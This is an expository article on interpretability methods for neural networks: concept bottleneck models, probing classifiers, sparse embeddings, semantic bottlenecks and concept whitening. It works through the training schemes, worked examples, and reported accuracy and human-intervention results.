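# Concept bottlenecks and sparse interpretable embeddings: training neural networks to separate their features

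## Features, concepts and training signals inside a network

Concept bottleneck models and sparse interpretable embeddings are two families of methods for making a neural network's internal values understandable to people. Each adds a training signal that acts on those values, so that individual units come to represent single ideas a person could name, such as "has a hooked bill" or "formal tone". Ordinary training optimizes only the final answers, so the steps between input and answer can take any form that produces them.

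*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a network that grades knee arthritis from x-rays. She may want to know whether the network found a bone spur, and whether the grade would change if she overruled that finding. A standard network predicts the grade directly from pixels and has no place where she can check or correct whether a bone spur is present.

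### What a layer computes

A network processes an input in layers, and the layers between input and output are its hidden layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit has a number, its activation, that depends on the input. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector. A layer of 300 units turns a photograph or a sentence into a list of 300 numbers, which can also be treated as a point in a 300-dimensional space. A direction in that space combines units in fixed proportions, such as one part of unit 4 to two parts of unit 17. A *feature* is any property of the input that the network represents in these numbers. A *concept* is a property that people can name and recognise. Some features are concepts, but many probably are not.

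A linear layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With two inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ this is

$$z = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b$$

where the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and the constant $b$ are numbers that training adjusts. Between linear layers, networks usually apply some simple non-linear function to each unit (replacing negative values with zero is a common one), because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. At the end, a network that sorts inputs into classes produces one score per class. That score is the logit. It can be any real number, and a fixed function then turns logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question the function is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 means 50 per cent and a logit of 3 means about 95 per cent.

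The loss is a number that measures the network's error, and it grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more examples. The chain rule is used to compute the gradient for weights in every layer, so early layers learn too, but in ordinary training they learn from an error measured only at the output.

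### Two units and two concepts

Suppose a network that identifies birds has a hidden layer of two units that encodes two unrelated facts about a photograph: whether the bird has a hooked bill and whether the background is grass. Here are two ways the layer could encode them.

| Photograph | Aligned layer (unit 1, unit 2) | Mixed layer (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| hooked bill, no grass | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
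| grass, no hooked bill | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| both | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the aligned layer, unit 1 means "hooked bill" and unit 2 means "grass". In the mixed layer, unit 1 goes up for a hooked bill and also for grass, which makes it *polysemantic*. The hooked bill has no unit of its own, since unit 2 goes up for a hooked bill on bare rock but stays at zero for the same bird on a lawn. The mixed layer still keeps all the information about both features. Half the sum of the two activations gives the hooked bill, and half their difference gives the grass.

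The next layer computes a logit for "hawk" that should equal three times the hooked bill plus one times the grass. This requires weights of 3 and 1 on the aligned layer, or 2 and 1 on the mixed layer. Both versions give the logits 3, 1, 4 and 0 down the table, so their loss is the same and there is no reason for training to end up at one rather than the other. Infinitely many other mixtures would do equally well.

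The aligned layer lets someone change one property without changing the other. For the photograph with both properties, setting unit 1 to zero in the aligned layer removes the hooked bill and leaves the grass, while doing the same in the mixed layer removes both.

In real networks, non-linear functions act on each unit separately, so some mixtures are harder to use than others, and a layer may carry far more features than it has units. If two units carry three independent concepts, no weighted sums of those units can recover all three exactly. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks, cites evidence of this crowding and treats how and why polysemantic units form as an open question. It also reports an observation that units with one meaning tend to acquire more during training, and the accompanying guess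 that mixing stores information more efficiently. If the guess is right, separating concepts should have a drawback. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this drawback an "alignment tax", meaning that representations people can read may have less room for everything else or may need additional labels.

### A second signal

Inner supervision is a training signal applied to a hidden layer in addition to the signal on the final output. In its simplest form the total loss becomes

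$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{inner}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the inner term weighs. If people have marked every training photograph for hooked bills and grass, the inner term can be a concept loss, for instance the squared difference between each unit's activation and its label. Over the four photographs in the table, the aligned layer then scores 0 and the mixed layer scores 8 (1 for the first photograph, 5 for the second, 2 for the third). The two layers still have the same task loss, but the tie is gone, and the gradient now pushes unit 1 down whenever it goes up for grass alone.

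This requires labels, and someone has to decide which concepts matter before training starts. At least two other methods can find concepts in a network, and each either leaves the network unchanged or works without labels.

### Probing a finished network

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a network that has already been trained. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an original network $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$ and has the activation vector $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a prediction $\hat{z}$ of some property, such as whether a word is a noun. $g$ is trained on its own labelled examples while $f$ stays frozen. If $g$ predicts the property well on examples it has not seen, the activations contain information about that property.

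A layer's activations may contain a concept that the network does not use. In the mixed layer above, a probe with a weight of one half on each unit recovers the hooked-bill value without error. If the next layer has weights 1 and −1, its output is twice the grass value and does not depend on the bill, but the probe is just as accurate.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same thing in trained networks. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained a comparison set on an equal number of pairs, about 70,000, drawn from the full data. Then they probed both sets for tense, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. In the simplest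 network, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, the probe reached 82.4 per cent after training on the full-data sample and 82.2 per cent after training on only past-tense pairs. Three recurrent networks showed gaps between 0.1 and 2 points.

Much of the tense information came from outside the task. All these networks started from GloVe vectors, lists of numbers representing words, which an earlier system had learned from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues instead started the simplest network from random vectors, with the full training data, probing accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. The control probably included some present-tense sentences, because the automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the established labels only 89 per cent of the time. The networks were also small and of an older type. Neither limitation does much to support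 the inference that a network uses information because a probe can find it, since that inference was never valid.

A probe can also mislead by memorising its training words. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted its accuracy from that of the first. Flexible non-linear probes often did well on both tasks, which suggests that some of their accuracy came from the probes themselves rather than from the network's activations. A probe that fails to find a property doesn't prove that the property is absent, because the probe may be too weak. To find out whether the network uses a property, one has to change the activations and watch the output, and the results that Belinkov reviews are mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better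 at sentences that test agreement between subject and verb. Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes could read easily, and the language model's performance did not always drop by much. So a network uses only some of the properties that probes find, and a probe's accuracy does not reliably show which ones.

### Features without labels

A probe needs a named property and labelled examples of it, so it can only find properties that someone thought to look for. Unlabelled methods look for structure in the activations, or encourage it during training, and leave people to name the results afterwards. Räuker and colleagues list many variants, including units that compete with one another for activation and autoencoders, which are networks that pass an input through a hidden layer and learn to reconstruct it. The best-known recent example is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs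 a network's activations from a long vector with only a few active entries. The features these methods produce are not guaranteed to match human concepts, and a theorem by Locatello and colleagues shows that the underlying factors of data cannot be separated without labels unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

### Training a layer to hold concepts

The remaining approach is to choose the concepts first and train a layer to represent them. Koh and colleagues take an existing network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The network's encoder turns the input into concept values, and its predictor, often a single linear layer, turns those values into the output. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 such works, uses the same division but splits the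 encoder into a stage that processes the raw input and a stage that detects the concepts.

The same paper also probed ordinary networks, which allows a direct comparison. On 11,788 photographs of birds, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, linear probes on a standard network got about 9 per cent of the attributes wrong, while the trained concept layers got about 3 per cent wrong. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical measurements as the concepts, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the concept layers. The comparison somewhat favours the concept layers, because the concept labels had shaped the whole encoder, whereas a linear probe can only reweight activations that already exist. Still, when the important concepts are known in advance, training on them works better than trying to find them later.

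The concept layer's position in the network matters as much as its accuracy. A network can also predict concepts on a side branch while the main branch computes the output from the input. This is still inner supervision, because the concept labels shape the layers that the two branches share. But Koh and colleagues point out that editing a concept value on the side branch doesn't change the output. Gao and colleagues apply a general criterion, counting a model as interpretable by design only if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the result. A bottleneck layer meets this criterion because everything the predictor receives passes through it. Its values therefore affect the output, but they may not represent the concepts they are labeled with.

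### Labels or sparsity

In a 2022 survey, Räuker and colleagues had already grouped several of these methods under one heading. They sort methods by the part of the network they explain and by whether they act during training or after it. They place bottleneck layers under supervised *disentanglement*, the attempt to bring units closer to a one-to-one match with interpretable concepts. Their examples include concept whitening, a method by Chen, Bei and Rudin that removes correlations between the units of a layer and then rotates the layer to line up with chosen concepts. They add that others used "inner supervision" to train bottleneck layers that separate features, and to learn sparse, interpretable embeddings (an embedding is a vector that stands for a word or other item).

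For bottleneck layers, the survey cites a paper by Koh and colleagues and two papers on "semantic bottlenecks" by Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019 and 2021). For embeddings, it cites *SPINE* by Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017). It also describes the main difficulty, *leakage*, in which "undesired information nonetheless makes it through the bottleneck", citing Mahinpei and colleagues.

SPINE is an odd fit for that list. Subramanian and colleagues took existing word vectors of 300 numbers each and trained an autoencoder to rebuild them from 1,000 units, with penalties that keep most of those units at zero for any one word. The training used no concept labels and had no task besides the rebuilding. The survey also cites the paper in its paragraph on unsupervised methods, which seems the better place for it. Like the bottleneck models, SPINE uses a penalty on a hidden layer to try to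 produce units that people can read.

The two kinds of penalty behave differently. A sparsity penalty needs no labels, but the features it favours depend on what occurs together in the data, which may not match how people divide things up. In the bird example, let the inner loss count the active units. If every photograph shows either a hooked bill or grass but never both, the aligned layer uses one active unit per photograph and the mixed layer uses two, so the loss favours separate units for the two concepts. The loss is the same if the units trade places, so someone still has to work out that unit 1 means "hooked bill". Suppose instead that every hooked-billed bird stands on grass, and that no other photograph has grass in it. The mixed layer then needs one active unit for these photographs and the aligned layer needs two, so the loss favours a single unit for "hooked bill on grass".

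Concept labels fix the names in advance, but somebody has to supply them. They would help less in that last collection, because the labels for "hooked bill" and "grass" would agree on every photograph. A unit that detected only grass could be named "hooked bill" and still have a concept loss of zero.

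## The concept bottleneck: how it is built, trained and corrected

A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for every training example, and it computes its answer from the concept values alone. Earlier systems used the same idea before it had this name. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues built a system that recognised faces and Lampert and colleagues built one that identified animals, and both systems first predicted attributes that people had chosen. Attributes let a system identify an animal missing from its training pictures if someone could list what the animal looks like. Networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon outperformed these systems. Koh and colleagues write that this left the impression of a trade-off between accuracy and readable concepts, which they tested with modern networks.

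Few researchers took up the idea at first. Knab and colleagues survey 2 works from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. The survey doesn't cover everything, so the totals are probably higher. More than 80 per cent of the surveyed works use only images.

### The model and its two losses

Each training example has an input $x$, a list of $k$ concept labels $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ and a correct answer $y$. The encoder $g$ and the predictor $f$ work one after the other:

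$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The hats mark values the network computes, as opposed to labels people supplied. The task loss $L_Y(\hat{y}, y)$ measures the error in the answer. The concept loss sums one term $L_{C_j}(\hat{c}_j, c_j)$ for each concept $j$. After training, the model needs only $x$.

Knab and colleagues point out that sending everything through the concept values assumes $y \perp x \mid c$, meaning that once the true concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the answer. This can easily be false. If two species share every attribute on the list, no predictor can tell them apart from correct concept values, even when the photograph shows a clear difference. The model then either makes more mistakes or packs extra information into its concept values.

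The concepts don't have to cause the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which could help predict an arthritis grade without causing arthritis. Changing the swelling value shows how the model's prediction responds, but it doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose swelling went down.

### Three ways to train it

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately. With $i$ running over the training examples,

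$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

The encoder learns from inputs and concept labels, and the predictor learns separately from concept labels and answers, so the task gradient reaches only the predictor. In use, however, the predictor receives the encoder's imperfect values, which it was not trained on.

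*Sequential* training starts with the same encoder, freezes it, and then fits the predictor to the encoder's output:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

The predictor can now adapt to the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder often gets bill length wrong, the predictor can give bill length a smaller weight. The task gradient stops at the concept values, so the encoder still learns only from concept labels.

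*Joint* training fits both parts together:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here the task gradient passes through the predictor and on into the encoder. For a single example, the gradient at concept value $j$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{c}_j} = \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}_j} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{C_j}}{\partial \hat{c}_j}$$

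Joint training is a known source of leakage because the task loss can pull concept values away from their labels. For example, suppose the concept loss is the squared difference between value and label, and the "white belly" value for a photograph of a gull already equals its label of 1. The gradient of the concept loss is then zero. If a higher value would raise the gull's score, the task loss still pushes the value up until it settles somewhere above 1, where the two gradients cancel. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model.

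When the concepts are yes-or-no questions, Koh and colleagues' independent predictor learns from zeros and ones, while their sequential and joint predictors take the concept logits. This makes the sequential and joint models harder to correct.

### One correction, step by step

Suppose a bird model has three concept values between 0 and 1 and a linear predictor for two classes. For one photograph the encoder gives blue wing 0.9, long bill 0.2 and white belly 0.7. The predictor computes

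$$\text{jay} = 2 \times \text{blue wing} - \text{long bill} = 1.8 - 0.2 = 1.6$$

$$\text{gull} = 2 \times \text{white belly} - \text{blue wing} + \text{long bill} = 1.4 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.7$$

so the model answers "jay", with a probability of about 71 per cent. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sees that the wing is grey and only looks blue in the evening light. She sets blue wing to 0 and leaves the other values alone. The jay score falls to −0.2 and the gull score rises to 1.6. The answer is now "gull", at about 86 per cent. Nobody retrained anything, and the encoder did not run again.

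The effect of a correction depends on the size of the change and on the predictor's weights. Correcting the wing moved the two scores 2.7 apart in the gull's favour. If she had instead raised white belly from 0.7 to 1, the gull's score would have risen by only 0.6, to 1.3, and the jay's score would still have been higher.

If the predictor takes logits, a user cannot mark a concept as absent by entering 0, because a logit of 0 means "undecided". Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 5th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data if the concept was absent, and to the 95th percentile if it was present. They call this procedure ad hoc.

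### Accuracy on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues ran all three schemes on two datasets. The first holds 36,369 knee x-ray observations from 4,172 patients, collected by the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). The task is to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, are ones radiologists use to assign the grade. Each x-ray has its own concept labels. No patient appears in both the training and the test data.

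The model classifies bird photographs from the CUB dataset into 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert had labeled 312 attributes, and these labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same labels. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

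Both encoders started from networks already trained on general photographs. The knee predictor had three layers, and the bird predictor was a single linear layer. The test errors were as follows, with knee errors as root mean square.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
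| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |
| Concepts on a side branch | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential model matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues describe the results as comparable overall, which is fair for the joint model, which was 2.4 points behind, but rather generous for the other two bottleneck models. The side-branch network is arguably the better comparison, since it also learned from the concept labels but could use the whole image for its answer. The joint model was 3.7 points less accurate than the side-branch network on birds.

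A third experiment gave the bottleneck a clear advantage. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7 per cent of test images, and the joint model in 48.2 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears on many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor guide to it. Koh and colleagues stress that the result depends on the choice of concepts and on the kind of change between training and test.

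The low concept error on birds should be interpreted with some caution. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-wide labels with the original marks for each photograph and found that they agree only about 82 per cent of the time. The causes include annotator error, parts hidden from view, and differences between males and females. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score far below 97 per cent. To reach that score, a model has to predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible.

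They also trained classifiers on the marks for each photograph, without the images, and the best named the right species 37.5 per cent of the time. They treat this as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because the marks are noisy. Still, bottleneck models that reach 76 to 80 per cent probably use much more than the visible attributes.

### What corrections gained in simulation

Koh and colleagues tested intervention with a program, without human participants. The program replaced predicted concept values with the labels and recomputed the answer. For knees, it corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts cut the error from just over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

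The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before correction, but more accurate once the program had replaced all ten values. This is expected, because its predictor had learned from true labels and was now receiving them. A joint model with too small a $\lambda$ got slightly worse when corrected, since its values no longer matched the concepts. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when the knee predictor was a single linear layer, even though accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain this. The smaller benefit is a drawback for the method, because a linear predictor is the easiest kind to read.

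For birds, the program corrected whole groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours at once, in random order. It had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. Corrections again helped the independent model most. Giving the joint model's predictor probabilities instead of logits made corrections work better but raised the error before any corrections from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

These bird results are optimistic because the "true" values that the program filled in were species-wide, so every correction also gave the model information about the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting all the concepts reduced the species error to zero, as one would expect if the full list of labels uniquely identifies each species. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs labelled with medical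 concepts, the error was still around 29 per cent with every concept corrected.

Species-wide labels can also make it harmful to correct a concept to match the photograph. Most black terns in the collection have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for these few birds, a correction helped only if it changed the underparts to black, the majority value. Entering white, as the photograph shows, could make the model predict the wrong species.

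Another detail had the opposite effect: when a part of the bird was out of sight, Koh and colleagues' program set the corrected values for that part to zero. In the predictor's input, zero means that a feature is absent, but a hidden wing may well be black. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs where the model had predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its starting level. Leaving hidden concepts alone would be safer.

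Shin and colleagues also found that corrections raised the average error on the skin photographs for sequential and joint models, regardless of which concepts they corrected first. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that errors can also rise on other datasets when several concepts are corrected, and attributes this to extra information in the concept values. Overwriting a value to correct the concept also removes any extra information the predictor was using.

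### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is limited, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing it on the bird photographs. To halve the species error, they needed 43 corrections out of 112 when they chose at random, but 12 when they started with the most uncertain values, meaning those closest to 0.5. Over the first 20 corrections, starting with the most uncertain values reduced the error by more than 0.8 percentage points per concept, compared with less than 0.2 at random.

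Checking the least confident values first works well only if those are the values the encoder gets wrong. In the jay example, the encoder's mistake is the wing (0.9), its most confident value, so the birdwatcher would check it last, after the belly (0.7) and the bill (0.2). If she confirms a white belly and a short bill, the scores are 1.8 for the jay and 1.1 for the gull, so the model is still wrong.

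Another rule estimates how far each correction would move the final prediction. It measures how much the class probabilities would change under each of a concept's two possible values, and weights the two changes by the encoder's probability for each value. In the example, this rule ranks the wing first, but only narrowly, because the encoder's probability for a non-blue wing is just 10 per cent. On the skin photographs, it did best of the rules usable in practice, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the gains on birds.

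The second rule needs more computation, because for $k$ concepts it runs the predictor $2k+2$ times, which is 226 times for the bird model. This is very little work when the predictor is a single linear layer, and Shin and colleagues expect the expert's time to matter more than the computation in any realistic setting. They also found that dividing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, with more for the hard ones, works better than giving every image the same number.

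Other work tries to get more out of each correction. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses separate validation images to tune its policies for choosing concepts, including a policy that follows a fixed order. Knab and colleagues describe methods by Singhi and colleagues and by Vandenhirtz and colleagues that update related concepts after a person corrects one. For instance, if a person marks the wing as not blue, the model could also lower its value for a blue back.

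### Corrections by people

In these simulations the corrector knew every label and never got tired. Sinha and Zhang's *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still called the effectiveness of human interventions an open question.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 12 people with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70 per cent of them, and could change the model's concept values with sliders. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 changes, of which only 14 changed the model's answer. Most changes left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time,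 and those who didn't were right 78.0 per cent of the time. The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts helped players choose the best move. Those with the stronger model did so 91.0 per cent of the time when it displayed its concepts and 84.6 per cent when it gave only its advice. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

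Furby and colleagues also suggest that using the sliders helped the skin experts avoid trusting the model too much. When the experts changed nothing, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time, well above its accuracy of 70 per cent. When they made changes, they agreed with its original answer 66 per cent of the time. But they made changes in only about 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and they presumably used the sliders when they already doubted the answer, which alone could produce the difference.

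The largest test so far is by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They recruited people online and analysed results from 705 of them. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Everyone judged ten items. The models used only six concepts, to keep the load on people low, and were right on eight of the ten items. Participants were correct this often:

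| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. The differences among the three kinds of support were not statistically significant in either task, and letting people change the concepts added at most one point over just showing them. People and model together did only about three points better than the model alone.

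People were more likely to change wrong concept values than right ones. In the sparrow task they changed 33 per cent of the wrong values and 5 per cent of the right ones. For emails, where a concept such as "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Sparrow judgements that involved a change were correct 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those that did not. There was no such difference for emails.

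In both tasks, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in the interactive sparrow group to 86 per cent, just significantly better than with the answer alone ($p = 0.049$). Those who remain may have been the more careful participants. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding the equivalent participants from the email task made no difference. But carefulness could matter more in an unfamiliar task, where looking closely helps. The researchers had also picked sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, so everyday images would probably be harder.

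Correcting concepts also slightly lowered people's trust in the model. In both tasks, compared with people who saw only the model's answers, those who had changed at least one concept gave it lower ratings when asked whether it was better than a novice. These lower ratings may well have been deserved, because the people who changed concepts had seen some of the model's mistakes.

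## Supervising a layer in the middle of a network

After its concept layer, the bird model in the previous section only computes one weighted sum per species. Other tasks need more computation after the concepts. To label every pixel of a street photograph, a network has to find local details such as wheels and windows and then combine them across large areas of the image. Several groups have therefore tried to attach concepts to a layer partway through a network, with more layers after it. A semantic bottleneck passes all the information through a few channels. Concept whitening keeps the layer at full width and turns its axes towards chosen concepts. Sparse concept anchoring fixes the position of one or two concepts and leaves the others free.

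### A narrow layer in a street-scene network

*Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019) proposed deep networks with a readable intermediate layer on which all the network's later computations depend. *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) tested such networks in more detail on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which every pixel belongs to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. It modified two existing networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. An image network computes the same units at every location, so each unit produces a map of values, called a channel.

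If the original network is a chain of stages $f_1, \dots, f_L$, the modified network computes

$$f_L \circ \dots \circ \hat f_{i+1} \circ f_{\text{SB}} \circ f_i \circ \dots \circ f_1$$

from right to left. The new part $f_{\text{SB}}$ is a linear layer that acts on each location separately and reduces, for example, 1,024 channels to 70. The next stage, $\hat f_{i+1}$, is the old one with its first layer rebuilt to accept 70 inputs. There is no path around the new layer.

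For the version with labels, Losch and colleagues chose 70 concepts from a separate image collection in which people had marked parts and materials pixel by pixel. The concepts were 59 parts, such as a car's headlight or a person's torso, and 11 materials, such as brick and foliage. They first trained only the new layer to predict these concepts, then froze it and trained the later stages on the street scenes. This is the sequential scheme from the previous section with a much more powerful predictor.

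The version without labels has a different constraint. It divides the new channels into one or more groups and pushes each location to use a single channel per group. A softmax function turns the scores $x_1, \dots, x_K$ in a group into positive values that add up to 1:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the function spreads these values. With two channels and scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first channel more than 0.9999. Losch and colleagues lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.01 during training. When using the trained network, they set the highest channel in each group to exactly 1 and the others to 0.

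They also tried keeping $T$ at 1 and penalizing the entropy of the values, which is high when several channels share the activity. This failed because the later stages still relied on the smaller values. In one early layer with four groups of 50 channels, keeping only the highest channel per group reduced accuracy from 74.0 to 36.7 per cent. With the falling temperature, the same step reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points.

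Their accuracy measure is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over all classes. For the version without labels, the table gives the best result at each position.

| Position of the new layer | PSPNet, with labels | PSPNet, without | MS-OCRNet, with labels | MS-OCRNet, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
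| No new layer | 77.6% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Early (512 channels before) | 76.4% | 73.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Middle (1,024) | 77.4% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Late (4,096 or 2,048) | 74.7% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Most of these losses are small for such a large cut in channels. The late PSPNet layer without labels had one group of 50 channels, so it passed on one of at most 50 codes per location, which is less than six bits. But Losch and colleagues compared against their own training runs, which used a simpler recipe than the best published one. They did not test whether a bottleneck would preserve the 85.1 per cent that MS-OCRNet had reached with the full recipe. They also tested only segmentation, so the effect on classifying whole images remains open.

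Two further results raise doubts about how much the concept labels contribute. Concepts relevant to street scenes gave better accuracy than concepts chosen at random from an irrelevant set, but Losch and colleagues claim this advantage only for small numbers of concepts. With many concepts, the later stages can perhaps extract what they need from almost any set of scores. The scores were also unbounded, and when Losch and colleagues passed them through a softmax in the late PSPNet layer, accuracy dropped from 74.7 to 43.0 per cent. The later stages may depend on small differences between scores that the softmax shrinks, although the softmax may also just have made training harder.

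### Scoring the match between channels and concepts

Losch and colleagues wanted a single number for how well a layer's channels match nameable things. Take a channel $k$ and a concept $c$. All pixels where the channel exceeds some threshold form a mask $M$, and the pixels that annotators marked with the concept form a set $L$. The match is

$$m_{k,c} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|} + \frac{\sum |\bar M \cap \bar L|}{\sum |\bar M \cup \bar L|}\right)$$

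where the sums run over all images and the bars mean "all other pixels". For each channel, they keep the threshold and the concept that give the highest match, $m_k$. The Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC) then integrates the share of channels that pass a minimum match $\xi$, as $\xi$ rises from 0.5 to 1:

$$\text{AUiC} = 2\int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[m_k \ge \xi]\, d\xi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ 2m_k - 1)$$

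A channel with a best match of 0.9 therefore adds 0.8 to the average, and a channel with 0.55 adds 0.1. The scale starts at 0.5 because an empty mask can score almost that much for a small object by matching the background.

Including the background makes the measure fairer to small concepts. For a channel trained on hair, the best match under plain overlap was "torso", at 0.07, while under the corrected measure it was "person", at 0.57, followed by "hair", at 0.55. The example also shows a weakness of AUiC, which gives credit for whichever concept fits best, even if it isn't the one on the channel's label.

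On 729 concepts, the layers with labels raised AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2. The layers without labels did much better on the 19 street classes, raising AUiC from about 0.05 to nearly 0.6 in the middle of the network. In the early layer, only the labelled version improved AUiC.

The higher score of the unlabelled layers is less useful than it looks, because their channels mostly match classes that the network has to output anyway. In the late MS-OCRNet layer, for instance, separate channels stood for road, building, person and rider. An engineer can use a "rider" channel to see where the network has reached its answer, but not which details led to it. The labelled channels match their concepts less well, but they are at least trained to detect wheels, windows and torsos.

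Losch and colleagues also measured stability, which is high when the match changes little with the threshold. In the middle layer it was 0.077 for the original channels, 0.099 for the labelled ones and 0.945 for the unlabelled ones. The last figure is almost guaranteed, because channels that only take the values 0 and 1 give the same mask at every threshold in between. The low figure for the labelled channels is more informative, because it shows that they still respond weakly to things other than their own concept.

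### Turning the axes towards concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) changes a layer's coordinate system but keeps all of its channels, whereas a semantic bottleneck discards most of them. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which centre each unit's values around zero and rescale them. Concept whitening replaces one of these with a layer that also removes correlations between units and then rotates the axes.

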